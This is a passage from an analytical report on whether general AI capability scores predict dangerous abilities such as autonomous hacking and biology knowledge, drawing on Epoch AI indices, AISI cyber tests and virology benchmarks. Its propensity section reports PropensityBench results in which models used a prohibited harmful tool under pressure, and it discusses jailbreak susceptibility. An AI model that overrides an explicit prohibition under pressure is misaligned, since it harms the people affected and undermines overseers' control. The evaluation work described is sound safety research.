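The curve has the same shape as the Rasch model, with an added slope α for each benchmark. When a model's ability equals a benchmark's difficulty, the expected score is 50%. Two models with no benchmark in common can still be compared through other models that have scores on both models' benchmarks. Ho and colleagues fitted the curve to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which covers about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs.

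Epoch AI publishes a regularly updated version as the Epoch Capabilities Index, which it says now combines 41 benchmarks. Epoch also offers separate versions for software engineering and mathematics, and a cyber version helps track hacking ability over time.

The single scale fits well. For benchmarks with more than 40 scores, predictions from the curve accounted for 81% of the variation on average. The scale also predicted models' time horizons, which were not in the table. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, that it completes at a stated success rate. Ho and colleagues related ability to the logarithm of the time horizon using about 60% of the models with known time horizons, then checked the relationship on the rest. Ability accounted for 85% of the variation, against a median of 62% for the 18 individual benchmarks with enough data.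 Pooling many tests therefore improves prediction, at least for long tasks of the kind that agents carry out.

The correlations between individual tests remain high too. Epoch AI finds a median rank correlation of 0.73 between benchmarks. It also compares pairs within one category, such as mathematics or coding, with pairs from different categories. One group has a median of 0.68 and the other 0.79, but Epoch AI's account is inconsistent about which is which. The index's correlations with its component benchmarks have a median of 0.90 but range from 0.46 to 0.96. Some benchmarks therefore correlate only weakly with the index even though they help determine it, and a dangerous capability outside the index could do the same.

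Ho and colleagues acknowledge that no single number can fully describe a model's capabilities. They also note that their benchmarks probably lean towards mathematics and reasoning, and that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would in effect double its weight. Their measure of "general" ability therefore reflects the tasks people have chosen to test.

### Deep and contingent explanations

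Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* examines why one dimension captures so much of the variance in scores. It applies the same principal component method to newer data, covering benchmarks created in 2023 or later and models with at least eight scores. The first component accounted for about half the variance, and every benchmark contributed to it positively. The 2024 figure was higher, at 70.8%, but the two aren't directly comparable because the newer data covers different tests and has many missing scores, which Epoch estimated from similar entries.

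A second, weaker component was borderline statistically significant when compared with the components of random data. Models scored higher on it if they did well at working as an agent, for example by operating a computer or doing office tasks, and lower if they did well at understanding video and very hard mathematics. The top-scoring models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, which is why the component is called "Claudiness". GPT-5, which ranked first on the general scale of Ho and colleagues, scored lowest.

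This second component matters more for danger than its size suggests. Hacking autonomously requires a model to act as an agent, and two models with the same general score may differ in how well they do that. Shanghai AI Lab's results contain a possible example. QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, did far better than GPT-4o on competition programming (90% against 51%) and on a mathematics competition (70% against 20%). But GPT-4o did better on a test of practical assistant tasks (35% against 9%) and solved seven hacking exercises to QwQ's four. With one attempt at 40 exercises, a difference of three could easily be chance.

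Epoch AI offers two explanations for why the first component dominates. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so improving it makes the model better at everything. In a "contingent" world, models have many independent abilities, and each takes separate work to improve. Customers want models that can do many things, so developers improve them all at once, and benchmark scores rise together much as they would in a deep world.

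AI has at times fit each explanation. AlphaGo was superhuman at Go and could do nothing else, as in the contingent world. Later, language models trained only to predict internet text overtook specialised systems at many language tasks, which fits the deep explanation. Epoch AI takes the second component as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic concentrated on coding agents and its models did not also become exceptional at advanced mathematics. Developers' heavy spending on specialised training data may be stronger evidence, although that training could generalise well.

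The difference matters greatly for dangerous capabilities because, in a deep world, a developer could hardly improve a model's biology, coding and planning without also improving its ability to help with weapons or break into networks. A weak general score would then be real evidence of safety, and the screening claim would be roughly true for general models.

If the link between general and dangerous capabilities is contingent, the correlation reflects what developers have chosen to work on. Dangerous abilities that resemble profitable ones would still rise with the general score. Hacking draws heavily on programming, which customers pay for, so it might keep pace whether or not the link is contingent. An ability with few lawful uses might lag well behind until somebody decided to train for it, and then it could rise with no change in the general score. Past correlations would not help predict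 that decision. Developers would also have more scope for prevention, because they could leave hazardous material out of training without making the model worse at everything else.

Epoch AI suggests testing the explanations by checking whether an unusual benchmark, one that no developer has trained for, correlates with the general component. But outsiders don't know what developers have trained their models on, so they can't tell which tasks are unusual. Even a test of dangerous skills, which few customers ask for, may not be unusual in this sense, because much of the knowledge behind it is ordinary science and programming.

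### Evidence for several factors

The dominant component may not measure an ability at all. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) argues that it appears to stand in for model size. Larger models do better at almost everything, so a statistical method that doesn't account for size will find one strong factor, which then gets labeled general capability. The 2024 data fit this reading. Ren and colleagues found that training compute, which rises with model size, correlated with hazardous knowledge at 0.91 for biology, 0.83 for chemistry and 0.86 for cybersecurity. Training compute alone could have been used to rank the models about as well as 12 benchmark results.

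Kearns proposes a statistical model in which a language model's size influences several separate capabilities, and these produce its benchmark scores, with some measurement error. On results from a public leaderboard, this model fitted better than a standard factor model by measures that penalise needless complexity, and the dominant factor disappeared. It also predicted results on tasks left out of the fitting more accurately than a method based on principal components. These findings are compatible with a common cause, which would be size. They suggest that a general score is most likely to be misleading for small models trained hard for one purpose.

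In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) collected benchmark scores for 39 models released between 2019 and 2025 to look for changes over time. The "G" comes from psychology, where *g* is the general factor behind people's scores on different mental tests. For the 19 models with results on all five core benchmarks, the first component accounted for 90% of the variance, compared with 40% to 60% in typical studies of people.

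Krakauer then removed this component. Seven of the ten correlations between benchmarks became negative, with an average of −0.24, which Krakauer interprets as specialisation hidden beneath the general factor. Much of this pattern follows from the arithmetic of removing the component. The five benchmarks had almost equal weights in it, so each model's five remaining scores must add up to roughly zero, and a model that is above its own average on one test must be below it on another. When scores sum to zero, the correlations between five equally variable tests average −1/4, regardless of the models' abilities.

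Within the remainder, competition mathematics and graduate-level science stayed positively correlated (0.59), as did simple arithmetic problems and short programming tasks (0.53). This suggests one group of tests for difficult reasoning and another for routine execution. Both groups consist of ordinary academic and coding tests, so the results don't show where weapons knowledge or hacking would fall.

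Krakauer also found that the first component weakened among recent models. On four benchmarks, its share of the variance fell from 92% for models released between March 2023 and March 2024 to 64% for those released from September 2024, when models trained to reason at length appeared. The 64% figure is based on four models, which Krakauer says is too few to confirm a second factor. Some decline would occur even if models had not specialised, because leading models were by then close to full marks on the older tests, and the small remaining differences are mostly noise.

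### Newer models do better at everything

Release date may create correlations between test scores across AI models, just as age creates a correlation between height and reading ability among schoolchildren aged 5 to 12. Developers improve most abilities from year to year, so scores on tests of any two of those abilities will correlate across a group that includes both old and new models, even if the abilities have nothing else in common.

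Epoch AI warns about this effect in its own figures. One test of time horizons covers models from GPT-2 XL, released in 2019, to Claude Opus 4.5, released in 2025. Models that far apart would rank in the same order on almost any benchmark. Another test includes only models released since December 2024, a period short enough that different benchmarks could rank them differently.

A partial correlation estimates how closely two scores move together among models of the same date. Let G be the general score, D the danger score and T the release date. Then

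r(GD given T) = (r(GD) − r(GT) × r(DT)) / √((1 − r(GT)²)(1 − r(DT)²))

Take an invented group of models in which the general and danger scores correlate at 0.85. The general score correlates with release date at 0.90, and the danger score correlates with it at 0.85. The calculation is

(0.85 − 0.90 × 0.85) / √((1 − 0.81)(1 − 0.7225)) = 0.085 / 0.230 ≈ 0.37

Controlling for release date lowers the correlation from 0.85 to about 0.37. Before this adjustment, the general score seemed to account for 72% of the variation in dangerous capability (0.85²). Afterwards, it accounts for only about 14% of the variation that release date leaves unexplained. In this example, release date predicts dangerous capability as well as the general score does, since both correlate with it at 0.85.

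Adjusting for release date can also remove part of the real relationship, since newer models are more dangerous partly because they are more capable. The right figure depends on the decision. A regulator choosing which of this month's models to test needs the adjusted correlation, because those models all have the same date. Someone forecasting next year's risk can use the overall trend, but has to assume it will continue, and gains little from the general capability score if release date predicts risk equally well.

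Krakauer made a similar adjustment with real data by subtracting each benchmark's trend over time. Release date alone accounted for 47% to 72% of the variation in the five core benchmarks. After the adjustment, the average correlation fell from 0.82 to 0.71 and the first component's share fell from 90% to 77%. All ten correlations remained positive.

Shares of 47% and 72% correspond to date correlations of about 0.69 and 0.85. Controlling for date would then lower a raw correlation of 0.85 only to about 0.70. This drop is much smaller than in the invented example because the real scores were less closely correlated with date. The tendency of newer models to be better at everything therefore explains part of the overlap between ordinary benchmarks, but probably not most of it. Krakauer included no test of dangerous capabilities, so it is unknown whether their correlation with general ability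 would fall as little.

The correlation also weakens when only the leading models are compared. Developers and regulators mostly need to tell strong models from slightly stronger ones, but the studies include very weak models that are easy to rank. Suppose danger rises linearly with general ability, with the same scatter throughout. A correlation of 0.85 across all models would then fall to about 0.63 in a group whose general scores are half as spread out. The studies can therefore justify ignoring a tiny model but give little help in choosing between two of the latest ones.

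The samples are also small. With 26 independent models, a correlation of 0.86 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.71 to 0.94, which is wide but clearly above zero. A partial correlation of 0.37 would have an interval of about −0.03 to 0.67, so a study of this size could not establish whether general ability is related to dangerous capabilities after controlling for time. The true uncertainty is larger because models from the same family share data and methods, so they aren't independent. Epoch AI included pairs of benchmarks with as few as five models in common, and a correlation of 0.73 across five models is compatible with no relationship.

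Adding more general models to the table would narrow the confidence interval, but would not rule out specialised exceptions that could refute the screening claim. For example, a small model fine-tuned for hacking would not normally appear on a public leaderboard.

### Propensity

All these correlations concern ability. Harm also depends on propensity, which a general score predicts much less well.

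*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi et al., 2025) tested whether 12 models would use simulated dangerous tools. Each of 979 scenarios placed the model in a job involving cybersecurity, biology, chemistry or the spread of AI systems. The model had a task and two tools for completing it, one safe and one harmful. Its instructions prohibited the harmful tool and described the consequences of using it. The safe tool always returned an error, while up to 12 messages put increasing pressure on the model, for example by citing a deadline or a financial loss. The harmful tool did the difficult part, so even a weak model could make the dangerous choice, and the test could measure propensity separately from ability.

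Under pressure, the models used the harmful tool in 46.9% of scenarios on average, ranging from 10.5% for OpenAI's o3 to 79.0% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Without pressure messages, the average was 18.6%. Sehwag and colleagues compared the rates under pressure with each model's rating on LMArena, a website where people vote for the better of two answers. The correlation was about 0.10, meaning that better-rated models tended to use the harmful tool very slightly more often. Sehwag and colleagues conclude that general capability is largely unrelated to a model's propensity to act safely.

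Twelve models are too few to support that conclusion. The 95% confidence interval around 0.10 runs from about −0.50 to 0.64, so the true correlation could be substantial in either direction. LMArena ratings are also an imperfect measure of general ability. Ren and colleagues found that an earlier version of the ratings had a correlation of only 0.62 with their own general score. The individual results are more persuasive. Two leading models of the same period, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, differed almost eightfold, so their developers' choices mattered a great deal.

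How often a model used the harmful tool also depended heavily on the conditions. Gemini 2.0 Flash used it in 3.7% of scenarios without pressure and 77.8% with pressure. When Sehwag and colleagues gave the tool an innocent-sounding name but left the warning in place, the rate for OpenAI's o4-mini rose from 15.8% to 59.3%. A single propensity score therefore has the same weakness as a single capability level, since it averages over situations in which a model behaves very differently.

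Some undesirable tendencies rose with general ability in the 2024 data. More capable models were more inclined to repeat a user's preferred answer (a correlation of 0.67) and tended to behave less ethically in text-based adventure games (0.50). Yet more capable models also tended to do better on a test of recognising what was ethical (0.82). PropensityBench shows the same gap between knowledge and behaviour, as the models almost always said, when asked, that they were not allowed to use the harmful tool. This supports Burnell and colleagues' decision to separate propensities from abilities such as reasoning.

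Misuse raises a related problem, because the model only has to comply with a user who intends harm. Ren and colleagues tested models' resistance to three kinds of jailbreak, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. Resistance had a weak negative correlation with general ability, between −0.28 and −0.43. The more capable models in that sample had more hazardous knowledge and were, if anything, slightly easier to jailbreak. Developers have changed their safeguards since then, so these figures are a poor guide to current models.

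Propensity can also fall sharply as ability rises, but in PropensityBench the direction differed between developers. Under pressure, OpenAI's GPT-4o used the harmful tool in 46.1% of scenarios and the later o3 in 10.5%, although o3 scores much higher on Ho and colleagues' scale of general capability (2.51 against 1.77). Among Google's models, the rate without pressure rose from 3.7% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 37.1% for the later Gemini 2.5 Pro.

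OpenAI's improvement may be smaller than it looks. When the harmful tool had an innocent-sounding name, o3 used it in 40.3% of scenarios and GPT-4o in 61.4%. Even a consistently low rate would measure only the model's tendency to use the tool in those scenarios. Anyone who got the model to help or stole a copy could still use its skills.

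## Hacking ability measured over time

The timing claim is about dates, which correlations across models don't show. To test it, researchers need to measure a dangerous capability repeatedly, in the same way each time, and compare the results with a general capability score. Hacking has the best record of this kind. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has tested leading models since November 2023, and Epoch AI combines published hacking results into an index. Their findings are mainly useful for testing the timing claim, and less so for the screening claim. They are of little use for testing the order claim, because neither organisation assigns models to ordered levels.

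### How AISI estimates a cyber time horizon

A cyber time horizon is a time horizon for hacking tasks alone. For AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the institute used a suite of self-contained tasks in which a model has to find and exploit a weakness in a target system. It timed human experts on over a third of the tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the rest. Each model then attempted the tasks with a cap of 2.5 million tokens per task. (Tokens are the words and word fragments that a model reads and writes.)

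AISI took its method from METR, a research non-profit that estimates time horizons for software engineering. The method fits a curve to a model's successes and failures, on the assumption that longer tasks are harder:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)^β)

Here *t* is the length of the task, *h* is the model's 50% horizon (the task length at which it succeeds half the time), and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. At 80% success, *t*/*h* equals 0.25^(1/β). If β is 1, a model with a 50% horizon of two hours has an 80% horizon of 30 minutes. AISI mostly reports the 80% horizon, which was 16 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

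AISI can only locate the curve if the model sometimes fails. Without the cap, recent models succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate a horizon. The cap keeps the results comparable, but the capped results understate what models can do. Newer models gain more from a larger budget, so the capped results probably understate the pace of progress too.

### Doubling times for hacking and software

AISI fits an exponential trend to the best models available at each date. If the horizon starts at *H*₀ and doubles every *d* months, then after *m* months it is

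*H* = *H*₀ × 2^(*m*/*d*)

The table shows what each published doubling time implies over a year.

| Series | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, hacking, estimated in November 2025 | 8 months | 2.8 times |
| AISI, hacking, estimated in February 2026 | 4.7 months | 5.9 times |
| METR, software, without Mythos Preview | 4.2 months | 7.2 times |
| METR, software, with Mythos Preview | 4.0 months | 8 times |

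AISI's estimate of the doubling time fell from 8 months in November to 4.7 months in February. The two figures cover different periods, which may explain part of the change. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives the 8-month figure as an upper bound for progress from early 2023 to mid-2025, and it used expert estimates of task length. The 4.7-month figure starts in late 2024, with the first reasoning models. Anyone who planned around the older figure would still have been badly wrong, because an eightfold increase takes three doublings, which is 24 months at the November rate and about 14 at the February rate.

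From late 2024 onwards, hacking and software horizons grew at similar rates, so the pace of software progress was a fair guide to the pace of hacking progress. AISI estimated that hacking horizons doubled every 4.7 months, and the estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any one model was left out. METR's doubling time for software, 4.2 months, falls inside that range. If both rates held for two years, software horizons would grow about 1.5 times as much as hacking horizons, and hacking would fall less than three months behind relative to where it started.

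This only partly supports the timing claim. Software engineering is closely related to hacking and doesn't measure general ability, and many of the same models determine both trends. Two abilities can also grow at the same rate while one reaches a dangerous level years before the other. AISI warns that its evidence doesn't show when AI will reach any particular threshold.

### The break from trend in spring 2026

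On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and gave access only to selected partners, as part of a programme to secure important software. AISI found that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 both substantially exceeded the 8-month and the 4.7-month trends. It could not tell whether this was an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend.

AISI also could not measure the size of the jump precisely, because its tasks had become too easy for the models. Only six tasks in the suite take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 solved five of them on every attempt, and the sixth as well once AISI removed the cap.

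Six tasks are too few to establish an 80% success rate. If they were a random sample of long hacking tasks, a model that could solve only 61% of such tasks would solve all six about one time in 20. AISI would need to see a model solve 14 tasks without a failure to rule out a rate below 80% with the same confidence. It also has only a few expert timings for the six longest tasks, so their lengths are uncertain.

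Even so, the trend lines would have underestimated the pace of progress. Going from Sonnet 4.5's 16 minutes to eight hours takes 4.9 doublings, or 39 months at AISI's November rate and 23 months at its February rate. Mythos Preview arrived about six months after Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025. Sonnet 4.5 may not have been the best hacking model of its time, and starting from a better one would shorten those forecasts, but it is very unlikely to shorten them to six months.

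Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combines about fifteen hacking benchmarks into a cyber version of Epoch's capabilities index and fits a straight line to scores since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of that line (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead (1 to 5 months). According to Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI*, the cyber version includes hacking benchmarks that the general index leaves out, so the two can diverge.

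### Whether general ability jumped as far

A seven-month lead in hacking counts against the timing claim only if general ability did not jump by a similar amount. If the general score was also seven months early, anyone watching it would have had fair warning. Two general indices differ on whether this was the case for Mythos Preview.

*How good is Mythos?*, an analysis written four weeks after the announcement, used published benchmark results and Epoch's public code to estimate the model's score on Epoch's general index at about 160.4, roughly one month ahead of trend. Replacing a flawed coding benchmark with a better one and adding a few missing tests raised the lead to two months.

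Anthropic's version of the index shows a much larger jump. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* estimates from Anthropic's chart that the score rose from about 153 for Claude Opus 4.6 in February to 161 for Mythos Preview in April, a gain that had previously taken about six months. Anthropic calculated that the trend had become 1.86 to 4.28 times as steep, depending on which earlier model it chose as the turning point.

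| Measure of Mythos Preview | Months ahead of trend | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch's cyber index | 7 | 3 to 13 |
| Epoch's general index, estimated from published results | 1 | −1 to 3.7 |
| The same, with a better coding test and a few additions | 2 | 0.3 to 4.5 |
| Anthropic's general index, converted to Epoch's scale | 1.6 | −1 to 4 |
| Anthropic's general index, against Anthropic's own trend | 5 to 7 | not given |

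On Anthropic's index, the general and hacking leads are about equal, so the timing claim holds. On Epoch's, the hacking lead is five or six months longer than the general lead. Epoch's index is the fairer comparison because its general and hacking trends both include models from several developers. Anthropic's chart includes only Anthropic's models, so catching up with rivals would make the company appear ahead of schedule. Its scores also rest partly on internal benchmarks, where the company may have worked harder to improve its results.

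The size of the gap is uncertain. If both of Epoch's ranges are 90% intervals with independent errors, a six-month gap has a range of roughly 1 to 12 months. With the two-month estimate of the general lead, the lower end is close to zero. The general figure is also an independent analyst's estimate, based only on the results Anthropic had published. It depends most on one coding benchmark that Mythos Preview may have partly memorised, and removing that benchmark would shrink the general lead and widen the gap.

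The choice of release date matters less. *How good is Mythos?* objects that Mythos Preview was dated from its announcement and other models from their general release, which makes Mythos Preview look early. If Epoch AI used the same April date for its cyber index, a later date would reduce both leads equally and leave the gap between them unchanged.

*How good is Mythos?* also disputes that hacking ability itself jumped. It pooled several tests and put Mythos Preview only 0.75 months ahead of the hacking trend, compared with 1.36 months for GPT-5.5. One reason it disagrees with Epoch AI is that it used results from AISI and Microsoft, which had tested an early version of Mythos Preview. Epoch AI agrees that this version was close to GPT-5.5, but bases its seven-month estimate on the stronger version that partners received in April.

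The other disagreement is about CyberGym, a benchmark on which models must make a program crash by using a known flaw. *How good is Mythos?* considers it a good test on which models can still score higher. It treats the CyberGym results as the best evidence against a large jump, since Mythos Preview scored 83.1% and GPT-5.5 81.8%. Epoch AI considers the benchmark nearly saturated, meaning models are close to the highest score they can achieve. Some descriptions of the flaws are too vague to use, and the instructions don't make clear that a crash caused by a different flaw won't count. When any crash counts, leading models succeed at least 95% of the time. Epoch AI's reading is more convincing because newer, harder benchmarks show a large gap between the two models.

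The two versions of Mythos Preview create a problem for any system that assigns one level to each named model. In the early version, hacking and general ability were both measured at about a month ahead. The April version had the same name but much stronger hacking results. AISI points out that a notable jump in capability doesn't always require a new model release.

A single general score hides similar variation in ordinary abilities. Mythos Preview was on trend at operating a computer, about one month ahead on a test of expert knowledge, three months ahead on the better coding benchmark and ten months ahead on the flawed one. Hacking is unusual because its lead appears in an average of about fifteen benchmarks, so one odd result matters less.

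Release dates are also a poor guide to an individual model's hacking ability. Nine days after Mythos Preview, Anthropic announced Claude Opus 4.7, which was back on the company's earlier trend in general capability. The Decoder reports that Opus 4.7 solved 48.6% of AISI's expert-level hacking tasks, against 68.6% for the early version of Mythos Preview and 71.4% for GPT-5.5. The difference between Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 was within the margin of error.

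### Attacks on simulated networks

AISI uses simulated computer networks, called cyber ranges, to test whether a model can carry out a whole operation, which separate tasks don't show. The model starts with access to the network and must plan and complete a long series of steps without human help. One range, "The Last Ones", simulates a company network and has 32 steps, and another, "Cooling Tower", is harder.

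The April version of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. No model had completed Cooling Tower before. GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts and never completed Cooling Tower.

These numbers are too small to rank the two models. If the models were equally good at The Last Ones, a difference at least as large as 6 against 3 would occur about 37% of the time. For 3 against 0 on Cooling Tower, the equivalent probability is about 21%. Epoch AI's finding that Mythos Preview was well ahead depends on combining these ranges with many other tests.

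A model's first full completion of a task can also look more sudden than the progress behind it. The early version of Mythos Preview was the first model to finish The Last Ones, but Claude Opus 4.6 had already reached step 28 of 32 in its best attempt. Mythos Preview was only slightly ahead of trend in the average number of steps completed. Danger thresholds usually depend on whether a model can complete the whole job, so models may cross them abruptly even when the underlying skill is rising steadily. A general capability score would not show that an earlier model had come within four steps of the end.

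Both ranges simulate small networks without defenders. They lack much of the security software that companies use, and a model faces no penalty for actions that would set off an alarm. The results therefore show that models can attack weakly defended networks, but AISI could not say whether Mythos Preview would succeed against well-defended ones.

### Exploiting flaws and finding them

Hacking also involves several skills that can advance separately. An attacker has to find a flaw in some software and then develop an exploit, which is a way to use the flaw to make the software do something it shouldn't. Most of the benchmarks in Epoch's cyber index measure exploit development, so the seven-month lead is mainly in that skill. Anthropic's own tests also support a lead in exploit development, since Mythos Preview often developed exploits that gave it full control over what a program ran, which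 earlier models could rarely do.

Epoch AI could not establish a similar jump in finding flaws, because no benchmark of that skill still had room for improvement. The main evidence for such a jump is a surge in reported flaws. At 21 notable organisations, the number of serious flaws reported was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April 2026 and 262% above it in May.

However, Anthropic had offered its partners up to $100 million in free use of its models, so the organisations were searching much harder than before. Earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget. AISLE, a security start-up, reported that even some small open models could recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic had used to showcase Mythos Preview. This matters for screening because a small model with a low general score would have part of a dangerous skill. But recognising a flaw in code that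 someone has already picked out is probably much easier than finding it among millions of lines.

Partners' experiences varied. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, considered Mythos Preview as good as elite security researchers. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, said that leading models did the equivalent of a year's security testing in under three weeks. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had already checked their code with several AI tools. Mythos Preview then found one minor flaw in it and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that it found problems better than the earlier tools.

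Epoch AI concludes that models were already very good at finding flaws, and that Mythos Preview's advantage came more from raising fewer false alarms and judging which flaws were serious. Finding flaws and developing exploits are connected, because a model that can develop an exploit can check whether a suspected flaw is real. But a cyber score that averages the two skills would still hide that exploit development jumped while flaw-finding may not have. The objection to using a single measure of general capability therefore also applies, on a smaller scale, to a single measure of hacking ability.

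### Results from later in 2026

By summer, testers were running out of hard tasks. In July, a few weeks before a US deadline for new testing standards, Constantin (2026) reported in *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests* that leading models were becoming too capable for the benchmarks to measure.

AISI responded with harder ranges, including Zero Energy, a simulated company network with stronger security controls. Unlike AISI's earlier ranges, it had no weak path deliberately left for models to find. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing it with help from the security firm SpecterOps, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). The UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design.

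AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved the range in all 11 runs that finished, and GPT-6.2 Astra in all 12. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer." The people who designed the test, and who had measured AI hacking most closely, misjudged when models would pass it, and anyone forecasting from a general capability score would have had less information than they did.

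Zero Energy was also saturated as soon as AISI used it, at least for the two strongest models. They had identical success rates and differed only in speed and cost. GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of 15.4 hours and $168 per solution, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes.

Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives general scores for two of these models on Epoch's index, 166 for GPT-6 Astra and 162 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The estimates in *How good is Mythos?* imply that the general trend rises by a little over one point a month, so the four-point difference represents three to four months of ordinary progress. This modest difference in general ability accompanied a rise in the success rate from 0% to 100%.

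A jump like this could come from slightly fewer errors per step, as in the earlier example of a 100-step task, so it doesn't prove that hacking ability grew separately from general ability. AISI also had no earlier Zero Energy results to draw a trend from, so nobody can say how many months early the Astra models were. But the result shows why it is hard to use a general score to predict when a hacking ability will appear. A cut-off between 162 and 166 would have sorted these two models correctly, but nobody could have known where to put it before running the test.

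Looking for the top score in software engineering would not have identified the risk either. GPT-6 Astra led Epoch's general index, but it scored 164 on the software index, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 167. AISI had not yet tested other companies' leading models on Zero Energy, so it is unknown whether Claude Fable 5.1 is also better at hacking.

AISI ran these tests with the models' cyber safeguards switched off, so they measure the models' ability, not what the public could get them to do. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching the network and that a set-up error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. Zero Energy answers part of the earlier objection about weak networks, but a real company can notice an intruder and respond.

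### What a lead of several months means in practice

Suppose a regulator had forecast hacking ability using only Epoch's general index and past trends. Mythos Preview would have reached its level of hacking ability about six months before the forecast date. If developers need six months to prepare safeguards, that error would leave them no time to do so. A regulator planning several years ahead could tolerate the error, because the forecast would still give roughly the right year.

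The regulator could act earlier by setting the trigger at a lower general score. Six months of progress is about seven points on Epoch's index, more than the four points between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. A trigger seven points lower would probably cover every leading model, so the general score would no longer help the regulator decide which of them to test for hacking. The regulator might still be able to use the score to exempt models far behind the leaders.

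General scores also change after publication. Lee gives Claude Fable 5.1 a general score of 164, while Mantell and Stewart (2026) give it 166 in *The Epoch Brief* on 23 October. Two points correspond to nearly two months, so revising the index could shift a trigger date even if the model stayed the same.

A six-month error also matters because strong hacking ability soon spreads beyond a few companies. AISI found that two recent open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, performed about as well at hacking as leading closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. Through most of 2025, the delay had been 6 to 10 months. In October, Mantell and Stewart put it at 6 to 7 months. If closed models gain a dangerous ability six months earlier than the general trend predicts, and nobody tests for it directly, open-weight models could have it by the date the trend predicted for the first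 closed model.

If spring 2026 was a single jump in hacking ability, a forecaster could correct for it by making every predicted date six months earlier. If hacking ability is now growing faster than general ability, the error in forecasts based on general ability will widen each month. AISI has estimated doubling times of both 8 months and 4.7 months. A forecaster who assumed 8 months when the true figure was 4.7 would underestimate the horizon by about half after one year and by more than three-quarters after two.

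## Biology tests, trials with people and specialised tools

Hacking tests measure what a model does by itself. In biology, OpenAI's High threshold depends on how much a model helps a novice, so researchers also have to study people using models. The evidence comes from written tests of models, trials that compare people with and without a model, and specialised tools that do one biological task extremely well. The written tests are mostly evidence about the order and screening claims, the trials about the timing claim, and the specialised tools about the screening claim.

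### Models that beat experts on paper

AISI has two private sets of more than 280 open-ended questions, one in biology and one in chemistry. They cover experiment design, laboratory techniques, the output of computational tools and general knowledge. Human experts averaged 38% in biology and 48% in chemistry. A model first beat the biology experts at the beginning of 2024. By late 2025 the best model scored roughly 61% in biology, about 1.6 times the experts' average. Models improved more slowly in chemistry.

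The first models to outscore biologists were not very general. In late 2023, the best models completed fewer than 5% of AISI's software tasks that take a person at least an hour, and in early 2024 they completed just over 10% of its apprentice-level hacking tasks. OpenAI told its staff in July 2024 that its systems were still at Level 1, Chatbots. A regulator who exempted every system below Level 2, Reasoners, from biology tests would therefore probably have exempted the first model to outscore biologists.

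Skills closer to laboratory work came later. A model first beat experts at troubleshooting experiments in mid-2024, and models began to write feasible protocols, the step-by-step instructions for an experiment, in late 2024. They first beat experts at troubleshooting from images in mid-2025, when the best models completed just over 40% of the hour-long software tasks. DeepMind's "most tasks" rule allows for models being unusually strong at particular tasks, but this unevenness is a bigger problem for screening, provided the tests measure something dangerous.

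There are reasons to doubt that general AI capability predicts dangerous capabilities. AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* says knowledge alone is "far from sufficient" for a model to match the laboratory support that a PhD researcher gives. It also says the experts compared with models included people with equivalent professional experience, such as at least four years in biosecurity policy, so beating that group is not the same as beating scientists who run experiments every day.

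The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), made by the biosecurity group SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety, uses a more demanding comparison: expert virologists answering troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. *AIs are expert level at many virology skills* reports that the experts averaged 22.1% with internet access. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% and beat 94% of the experts on questions matched to their specialties. *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks* (Justen, 2025) compared 27 models released between November 2022 and April 2025 and found that the best score on the text-only part of the VCT had more than quadrupled.

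The scoring makes these differences look larger than they are. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, describe the format: each question lists four to ten statements, and the test-taker must identify all the correct ones. If someone judges each statement correctly with probability *s*, and errors are independent, the chance of getting a question with *k* statements right is

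P(correct) = *s*^*k*

With seven statements, a score of 22.1% corresponds to judging about 81% of statements correctly, and 43.8% to about 89%. On these assumptions, o3 scored twice as high as the experts by judging about eight percentage points more of the statements correctly. Random guessing would score less than 1%.

Scores have kept rising, and SecureBio reported in 2026 that a pre-release model had the highest VCT score of any model it had tested. But GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4 scored higher than that model on two related tests, one about human pathogens and one about molecular biology, when only the questions they agreed to answer were counted. Opus 4 dates from May 2025, so an older model may still have led on some hazardous knowledge. However, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4 refused 35% to 90% of the questions, and the ones they answered may have been easier.

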